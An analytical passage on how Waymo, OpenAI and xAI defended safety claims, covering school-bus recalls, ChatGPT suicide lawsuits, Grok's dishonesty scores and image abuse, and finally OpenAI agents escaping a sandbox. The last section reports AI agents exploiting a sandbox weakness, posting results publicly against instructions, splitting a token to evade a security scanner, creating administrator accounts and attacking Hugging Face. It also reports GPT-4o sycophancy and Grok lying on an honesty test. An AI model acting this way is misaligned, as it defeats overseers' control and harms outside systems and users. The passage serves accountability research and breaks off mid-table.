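Waymo reports deaths together with serious injuries because it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone with those from human driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an American fatality rate of 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. At the middle of that range, human drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have crashes that kill about 3.4 people.

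If a fleet drove this distance with one death, compared with the 3.4 expected for human drivers, that would not show it was safer. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have one death or none about 15% of the time, and the 95% interval for the fleet's death rate would run from almost zero to about 1.6 times the human rate. A fleet with half the human death rate would typically need to drive about a billion miles to demonstrate the difference, and one with a 20% lower rate would need more than five billion.

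This arithmetic makes the comparison look more reliable than it is. The national rate includes driving on freeways and rural roads, and Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average. A fleet's software also changes long before the fleet has driven a billion miles, so the early miles may be weak evidence about the current version.

Small numbers cause the same problem within cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, and would have none about 15% of the time by chance.

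### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta did not remain stopped for one, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in one of them the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

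Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer complaining that five of the 19 violations came after that letter. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and that Waymo refused.

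In December Waymo recalled over 3,000 cars, which for a software fault means filing a defect report and updating the fleet. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo admitted that cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again too early. Its statement that every affected car already had the new software was, in Downer's terms, a redemption defence.

Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, also cited average crash rates. In the statement announcing the recall, which The Robot Report printed, he said that Waymo had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers". That may well be true, but it has little bearing on the fault, because a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count, however dangerous the manoeuvre.

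Waymo's average safety record would hardly have changed even if the fault had led to children being hurt. If it had caused 20 extra injury crashes by June 2026, Waymo's total would have risen from about 183 to 203, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen from 82% to 80%. A fleet can therefore prevent hundreds of injuries overall and still have a defect that no regulator should tolerate. The remedy is to fix the defect, and the good average is a reason to keep the cars running in the meantime only if they can avoid the dangerous situation. The Austin district had proposed a way to do that.

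Peña also said that Waymo's performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers", and noted that human drivers in Austin committed over 10,000 such violations a year. Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires knowing how many stopped school buses each encountered, but Peña said only that Waymo's cars encountered thousands of school buses a week across the country.

The violations continued after the recall. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the Austin district had counted 23 by late January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce rules, opened its own inquiry that month. According to its preliminary findings, summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a bus on 12 January and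 prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which gives some support to Peña's view of human drivers. But the incident also suggests that repairing the driving software was not enough, because a remote assistant could overrule the car's correct decision to stop.

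On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 Waymo cars to investigate whether a recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo declared the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Both statements can be true. The Austin district alone had recorded about five violations a month in the autumn and early winter. At that rate, there should have been at least 20 more in the four or five months of term between March and November. If schools and police were still looking for violations as carefully as before, the absence of citations is good evidence that the later software is better. That evidence does not justify what Waymo told NHTSA in December. The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, so its final report is due in early 2027.

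### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, she had got out of the last car in a queue of five and crossed quickly between it and the car in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

Waymo published its defence five days later. It said that its car had braked to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said this difference demonstrated the safety benefit of its technology. Downer would call this an interpretive defence, because the company presented the collision as a success.

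The model is one of several comparisons that Waymo uses when testing software. They replace the car with an imaginary driver who is sober and already looking at the danger, then calculate when that driver would react. This is a more demanding standard than the average driver. If the figures are right, the benefit was large, because a car moving at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of the same car at 14 mph. Reviewers approved the general model, but their approval does not cover the figures for this collision.

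The more important limitation is that the comparison starts both drivers at the same speed. A careful person who saw a line of parents' cars outside a school might already have slowed down. By a rough calculation, a driver who had slowed to 15 mph might not have hit her. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so the braking that took Waymo's car from 17 mph to 6 mph would have stopped a car travelling at 15 mph in the same distance.

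NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation on 28 January to examine how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether they keep to speed limits. Those questions could remain open even if Waymo's model is entirely correct about reaction times. The NTSB is also still investigating, and has not said in its preliminary findings whether the car should have been going more slowly.

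### Concealment and open argument

Waymo's statistical defence is much better than Cruise's response. Waymo gave a speed, a comparison and a named method, so critics could see which assumption to challenge. It also publishes the identification numbers of the crash reports behind its averages, and IIHS could test its general claim with a different method. Cruise's employees let a meeting end without mentioning the dragging, which deprived regulators of the fact they most needed to decide whether the cars should stay on the road.

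A company that is open about its averages can still direct attention away from a fault, because it chooses which statistic to cite. Waymo has tended to cite crash statistics when the complaint was about something else. In December 2025, for example, its cars froze during a power failure in San Francisco and blocked other traffic (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). A stalled car does not affect the crash rate unless another vehicle hits it.

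In May 2026 Waymo recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. In November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on all US freeways and filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents and repeated that its technology outperforms human benchmarks, though its published benchmarks do not include freeways.

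## ChatGPT and self-harm: OpenAI's public admissions and its defence in court

ChatGPT has no obvious equivalent of Waymo's crash rate. OpenAI has supported its safety claims mostly with test scores that measure how often a model's replies follow the company's rules. In 2025 OpenAI conceded on its website that its tests had missed important faults. But when the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company, its lawyers told the court that he had misused ChatGPT.

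### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the language model it had launched in ChatGPT the previous May. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's staff had seen the problem by Sunday 27 April. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the episode.

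OpenAI followed with a longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while. It released the update because users had liked it, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

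The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. In such trials OpenAI measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new training signal also used. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in both training and the trial, so the trial was not an independent safeguard. The testers' unease was vague, but it came from a different source.

OpenAI's post was unusually candid. The company disclosed the warning it had overruled and tried to redeem itself with a specific promise to block future releases over behavioural faults, even when the measurements looked good.

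The rollback fixed less than it seemed to, though. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes fallen short "in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The April update was in use for only a few days, so this presumably also applies to the version OpenAI restored.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) describes their allegations. Raine had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided suicidal thoughts to it. His parents allege that the chatbot urged him to hide these thoughts from his family and gave him explicit instructions.

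They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age. Yet a photograph showing clear preparations, which he uploaded on the day he died, received a risk score of 0%.

The sycophantic update cannot have contributed to Raine's death, because he died two weeks before its release. He had presumably been using the version that OpenAI later restored and described as giving "more balanced responses". His parents therefore have to show that GPT-4o was defective before the update.

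### Perfect scores on single messages

In the complaint, as PPC Land reports it, the parents' lawyers say that GPT-4o scored 100% at identifying self-harm content in single-message tests, but only 73.5% in conversations with several turns. They attribute these figures to the system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI published 15 months after it launched GPT-4o, and accuse the company of having "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores".

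In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that both models, and the earlier o1, scored 100% in each of the two self-harm categories of its older, standard refusal test. According to *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, a set of notes on the company's tests, OpenAI describes this test as largely saturated, meaning that models do so well on it that it can barely distinguish between them.

A model can get a perfect score on a test of single messages and still fail someone who talks to it for months. If a model handles 99.5% of messages about self-harm correctly, it has about a 60% chance of a perfect score on a 100-message test. Over 377 messages, the number OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged in Raine's case, it would fail about twice on average, with an 85% chance of at least one failure.

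This calculation assumes that the model is as reliable at the end of a conversation as at the start. But a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so hundreds of earlier messages can influence what it writes next. A user can also reveal a danger gradually, in messages that each look harmless. A test that puts each message in a new conversation cannot detect either problem.

The drop from 100% to 73.5% probably overstates the effect of length. OpenAI's newer multi-turn tests are built around cases its models had been getting wrong, so the conversations are harder as well as longer. For the same reason, 73.5% doesn't mean GPT-4o failed in a quarter of real conversations about self-harm. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would have to make the same request at the start of a conversation and again after many messages.

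The accusation of concealment is also weaker than the criticism of the tests, because the lawyers found the lower score in a document OpenAI had published. Fortune (2025) reports that an outside study of how chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts had the same gap as OpenAI's tests, since it did not include any back-and-forth conversations.

### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. The post doesn't name Adam Raine, but refers to "recent heartbreaking cases". OpenAI wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It said ChatGPT might, for example, correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI also admitted that its automated classifiers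 sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. Both admissions closely fit the parents' allegations.

In October, OpenAI announced improvements to ChatGPT made with help from more than 170 clinicians, and it published figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| OpenAI's figure | How it was obtained |
|---|---|
| 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Estimate from real conversations |
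| 65% fewer replies about self-harm that fall short of OpenAI's standards | Estimate from real conversations |
| 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | Clinicians' ratings in difficult conversations (n = 630) |
| 91% compliance, up from 77% for GPT-5's August version | Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations |
| Over 95% reliability in long conversations | Estimate from a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail |

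ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025 and over 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). 0.15% of either figure is roughly a million people a week. The estimate is sensitive to detection errors because such conversations are rare. If the detection system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15%. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change the figures substantially.

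OpenAI didn't publish the failure rate from which it calculated the 65% reduction. The reduction would leave 3.5% of replies falling short if the original rate was 10%, but 0.35% if it was 1%. That difference matters because about a million people are affected each week. The compliance scores can't be used as the missing rate, because OpenAI chose difficult test conversations and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI also wrote the definition of a good reply. The clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so compliance is partly a matter of opinion.

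OpenAI's later documents make part of the improvement look doubtful. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the score for conversations in which users express an intention to harm themselves rose from 87.4% for the August version to 93.3% for the October one. In the system card for the next model, GPT-5.1, OpenAI gave both versions 89.3%. The gain in handling requests for instructions was 8.5 percentage points in both documents.

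Scores have not risen steadily since then either. For the fast "Instant" versions of its models, OpenAI reported self-harm scores of 83.6% for GPT-5.1, 93.6% for GPT-5.2, 88.4% for GPT-5.3 and 87.8% for GPT-5.5. It ran these tests without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, so users may have been better protected than the scores suggest.

Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests in which a simulated user holds an extended conversation with the model about self-harm or other mental health problems. These tests much more directly address the weakness it had admitted in August 2025. The company was still working on that weakness in May 2026, when it announced further changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

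### What OpenAI told the court

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit on 25 November 2025, four weeks after publishing its October figures. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company's lawyers called Raine's death a tragedy that "was not caused by ChatGPT". They argued that Raine had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before he used the chatbot, and that it had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The Decoder reports that they also claimed he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the chatbot's warnings.

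OpenAI's lawyers also attributed the harm to the teenager's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to LexisNexis, which cites NBC's report on the filing. Feedbagel's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations* lists the rules they cited, which require teenagers to have a parent's or guardian's consent to use ChatGPT and forbid users to bypass its protective measures or use it for suicide or self-harm.

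On the same day, OpenAI published a gentler account for the public, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). The company expressed sympathy for the family and said that its court response included "difficult facts" about Raine's mental health, but it did not mention misuse or the terms of use.

Defendants usually list every defence they might need, and the "and/or" in OpenAI's passage on misuse suggests that its lawyers were doing so. The two accounts are also not strictly contradictory, because ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations without that weakening having caused this death. Someone who had been suicidal for years might have died without using a chatbot, and the Raines will have to persuade a court otherwise.

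But that argument is about causation. If ChatGPT gave a suicidal teenager instructions it was trained to withhold, the safeguard failed, whatever a court decides about the cause of death. The 100 referrals don't show that the safeguard worked, because a conversation in which it fails can also include referrals to help. In OpenAI's own example from August, ChatGPT first offers a hotline and later gives a dangerous answer.

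### Was the misuse foreseeable?

The passage on misuse is a compliance defence, and Downer's objection that assessors should expect some people to break the rules is especially strong here. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise suicidal users and direct them to help, a safeguard needed mainly when someone is doing, or about to do, what the terms forbid. An assessment that assumed everyone obeyed the terms would leave out many of the people the safeguard is meant to protect.

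The Raines' lawyers had anticipated the defence, writing in the complaint that the death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". American product liability law generally expects manufacturers to plan for misuse they could have foreseen, and plaintiffs in similar suits make this central to their claims. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, reports that these plaintiffs present chatbots as consumer products whose design and warnings create foreseeable risks.

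There is good evidence that OpenAI foresaw the general danger. It says it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, and that it tested them for this. The rule on parental consent is also a weak defence, because ChatGPT had no parental controls until September 2025. The October estimate of about a million users a week helps the plaintiffs less than it looks, because OpenAI published it six months after Raine died.

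OpenAI has a better argument about how people used ChatGPT. In May 2025 it wrote that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. It could say that it expected brief questions about suicide, but not a teenager who would confide in the chatbot for months. That might help OpenAI on foreseeability, but OpenAI would also be conceding that it had not assessed the product for a use that was becoming common.

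The claim that Raine disguised his intentions is harder to judge. A model may be unable to detect that a question supposedly asked for a story is really about the user. But if the Raines' figures are right, OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of messages, so the disguise often failed. OpenAI submitted the full transcripts under seal and accused the family of quoting selectively. In December it reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

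### The lawsuits in late 2026

A California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026. The original request covered eight of them, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco by 1 December.

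One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, announced the suit in October along with two others. The family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death after he said he was suicidal. If true, ChatGPT failed in a similar way six months after OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. A single case is compatible with that figure, but it would show how serious the remaining failures can be.

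In April a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, continue its suit alongside a state case over his mother's death. The ruling decided only whether both suits could proceed, not whether ChatGPT was to blame (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, making many claims similar to those Meta had recently settled (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

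At the start of December, a central question in the California cases was still whether ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls it a "software based service". If the court agrees, the families could lose their strict product liability claims, which don't require proof that the company was careless. They would then depend more on showing negligence, for which it matters what OpenAI knew about its safeguards and when. OpenAI's public admissions are already part of the negligence argument. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyers quote the company's statement that GPT-4o's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

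## xAI: how it explained Grok's failures

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which also answers users in public on Musk's social network X. xAI has made fewer checkable claims about Grok than OpenAI has about ChatGPT. The firmest were two numerical limits in its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025. xAI (2025) said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on a public test called MASK.

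For each of MASK's 1,000 questions, the tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful, records its answer, and then asks in a neutral setting what it believes. The first answer counts as dishonest if it contradicts a belief the model holds consistently. xAI's limit was lenient, since a model could lie on 499 questions and still pass. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger the limit was meant to address.

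### Missing the limit within a week

Six days after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that was dishonest on 71.9% of the questions. xAI wrote in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns", because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But the same card says xAI ran its general safety tests because people could use the model for ordinary chat, which undermines the claim that the results weren't relevant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also points out that the limit had no exception for coding models.

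The next model, Grok 4 Fast, also exceeded the limit, but only when it answered without reasoning first. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it was dishonest 63% of the time in that mode and 47% of the time when it reasoned first. Telling it to be truthful reduced the rates to 54% and 21%. xAI had claimed in its framework that it "directly instructs its models to not deceive", but it acknowledged in the card that the released version had no such instruction. xAI still rated the model's overall risk as low.

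The other scores in this table come from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate | Under 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Only with reasoning |
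| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Yes, narrowly |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% (modified test) | Yes |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9% (different grading) | Yes |

With 1,000 questions, chance can move a score by about three percentage points, so a score of 49% is not enough to establish that Grok 4.1 was under the limit. The last figure isn't comparable with the others, because xAI stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role. That may well be a better way to grade, but it makes the improvement since 2025 hard to measure.

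### The current framework

In its update of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) kept both limits word for word and stated that the document complied with California's law on frontier AI. The current version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, omits both limits. xAI (2026) says it will proceed with a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". It refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but gives no values for them. The framework covers weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but doesn't mention hateful output or sexualised images of real people, the failures for which Grok is best known. xAI also says that it may retest a model after a serious incident and that it will send incident reports to the authorities when the law requires it.

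Six weeks later, xAI claimed in the Grok 4.6 card that the model scored "below the FAIF safety thresholds" on dangerous knowledge (FAIF is the framework). Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on one of the relevant tests, which asks how to troubleshoot virology experiments. That is about three times the 22.1% that xAI's Grok 4 card gave for human experts. Readers cannot check whether the score is below the threshold, because the framework doesn't state one.

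xAI does report that Grok 4.6 refused 100% of the dangerous questions in its internal biology and chemistry tests. That would easily satisfy the old one-in-20 limit if the questions are comparable. In 2025, when the limit was in force, the cards for Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast gave no score against it.

### Two unauthorised changes

The first three of Grok's four best-known failures happened before xAI's August 2025 framework existed. A draft was available from 20 February 2025, but xAI (2025) expected to apply it only to future models "not currently in development". The company promised an update within three months but missed the deadline.

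In the same month, users discovered a new line in Grok's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before every conversation. The line instructed Grok to ignore sources claiming Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line and said Musk had not been involved.

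This was a compliance defence, but Babuschkin also admitted, according to eWeek, that xAI's code reviewers had missed the change. The admission matters more, because code review is meant to catch an individual's mistakes regardless of their previous employer.

In May 2025, three months after the previous incident, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt and said that someone had circumvented its review process. It promised stricter checks on prompt changes, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of the system prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub. Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, which xAI attributed to the same change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

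xAI's explanation may be true, but two such changes in three months suggest that staff could alter Grok's public behaviour fairly easily. Publishing the prompt was a useful remedy because outsiders could check it. It was also a limited one. Users had been able to read Grok's prompt in February, which is how they found the line about Musk and Trump, but only after Grok had begun to follow it.

### Code "upstream" of the model

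On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July the company apologised and said that an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot had, for 16 hours, added old instructions that made Grok imitate the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI said the update was independent of the underlying language model. It removed the code and said it had restructured the system to prevent further abuse.

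The explanation is specific and technically plausible. A chatbot consists of a language model and the instructions and code around it, and a fault in any of them can produce a terrible reply. But users deal with the whole product, so assessing the model alone cannot show whether the product is safe. The model also had a weakness of its own. xAI identified instructions for Grok to be blunt, to match the tone of a post and not to worry about offending people who are "politically correct", but none to praise Hitler. Different instructions might expose the same weakness again.

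May's main remedy was also poorly suited to this fault, because publishing a system prompt doesn't reveal instructions that other code adds to it.

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the posts. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that it came without a system card, which other leading developers normally publish. The card followed on 20 August. It rated the model's overall risk as low and did not mention what had happened in July. In the framework it published that day, xAI cited Grok's presence on X as a safety measure, because the company could watch for problems there and respond rapidly. It also claimed that its models "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings. Six weeks after the Hitler posts, that sentence needed at least an explanation. xAI could have argued that the posts came from a brief software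 fault, but it left them out.

The closest these cards come to a relevant test is a measure of political slant, where 0 means none and 1 means significant bias. Grok 4 scored 0.36 in August, and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.79 in September. xAI nevertheless wrote in the Grok 4 Fast card that its safeguards improved the model's political objectivity.

A similar but smaller failure followed in November 2025, when Grok generated a French-language post with the false claim that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection. French prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X.

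### Sexualised images of real people

Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025) reported in May that Grok would undress photos of women when asked, eight months before the images of January 2026. In late December 2025, X made it easier to edit pictures with Grok. Huge numbers of users then asked it to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results publicly.

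Musk wrote in a short post on 14 January that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" generated by Grok, adding "Literally zero." He said that Grok makes images only when users request them and refuses anything illegal, and that xAI immediately fixes the bug if "adversarial hacking" gets round that refusal.

A week later, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued, estimated that Grok had posted about three million sexualised images on X over 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group classed about 13,000 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised, 101 of which appeared to show children, and scaled these counts up to the 4.6 million images Grok had posted in that period. Allowing for sampling error, the number that appeared to show children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *The New York Times* separately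 estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualised images of women.

These estimates do not strictly contradict Musk. The Center counted people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised, while Musk spoke only of naked images that he knew about. The Center also judged ages by appearance and didn't examine the original photos, some of which may already have been revealing. More direct evidence against Musk came a week before his denial, when the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, reported topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum. The attribution to Grok depends on the word of forum users, who said they had used it to make the images.

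On 9 January, X let only paying subscribers generate images through Grok's replies, which did not make the images less harmful. On 14 January, it announced that it would stop all users from using Grok to edit photos of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photos of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The difference could be due to chance, so the tests give little sign that the fix was working in the chatbot. They do not show whether it worked in public replies on X.

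Britain's communications regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened investigations in January, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. California's attorney general also ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing such images. These early steps were not final findings of liability. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" on 22 January and described its content moderation as failing.

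### Why so little was contradicted

The images were the only one of the four failures to happen while the framework was in force. Undressing people in photos broke neither of its limits, which covered restricted biology questions and lies on MASK. The images do count against a vaguer passage, in which xAI said it trained and instructed its models to decline requests showing clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. But xAI could say it had kept that commitment, because the passage covers only how it trains and instructs its models, not how often they decline such requests.

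The incidents also do not disprove xAI's test scores. In its 2025 cards, xAI reported that its models answered a fraction of 0.00 of a set of criminal requests, including requests for child sexual abuse material. The tests measured written replies, and the image generator, Grok Imagine, is a separate tool. In the April 2026 card, xAI noted that Grok 4.20 could use this tool but reported no tests of the images. The 0.00 figure may be correct, but anyone who read it as a claim about Grok as a product would have been badly misled.

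xAI's results also got worse in places where it had set no limit. In a test where hidden instructions try to hijack a model that is using software tools, attacks succeeded against Grok 4 in 2% of cases and against Grok 4.20 in 33%. The rate at which the models carried out malicious tasks rose from 14% to 30%. Differences in the test conditions may explain part of this. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 did not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations", a statement with no number attached that either result could refute.

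xAI's two numerical limits let critics identify a breach within a week. Removing the limits made another such breach impossible but did not make Grok any safer. In December 2025, xAI had said it would adapt the framework "in response to incidents". An obvious incident occurred in the first half of 2026, but the June version still omits sexualised images.

Outsiders can still judge such a company by standards it didn't write. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on areas like risk assessment and governance, moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade.

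## OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task without supervision. OpenAI's published safety claims were mostly about its products, but the breach began in its research environment.

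### What OpenAI had published

OpenAI previewed its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners in June. It treated Sol as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and wrote that it had safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". OpenAI said Sol did not cross the higher "Critical" threshold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, repeated the High rating and called the safeguards "our most robust yet".

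These claims covered Sol as customers would use it, not Sol with its safeguards switched off for testing or the unreleased research model that did most of the damage in July. The relevant claim for those two was that the test environment would contain them.

OpenAI had evidence that containment was getting harder. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work for very long periods, that staff used internally. They told it to post some results only on Slack, the workplace messaging service. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to keep it from affecting outside systems) and posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another case, it split a password-like token in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

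OpenAI paused access to this model, added a monitor that reviewed its whole course of action, and replayed some of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and wrote that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" since.

On 20 July, the day that post appeared, OpenAI's security staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created inside the company's systems, and found evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The sentence may have been literally true, because it covered one model in limited internal use, but it was a poor guide to how well OpenAI was containing persistent models in general.

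### Ten weeks of events

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Artifactory is a program from which the agents could download software packages. It had internet access, which the agents were not supposed to have in these tests. ExploitGym is a test that gives a model a program with a known weakness and asks it to exploit that weakness to retrieve a secret string, called the flag.

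| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time an OpenAI team notices agents' messages and forbidden internet access |
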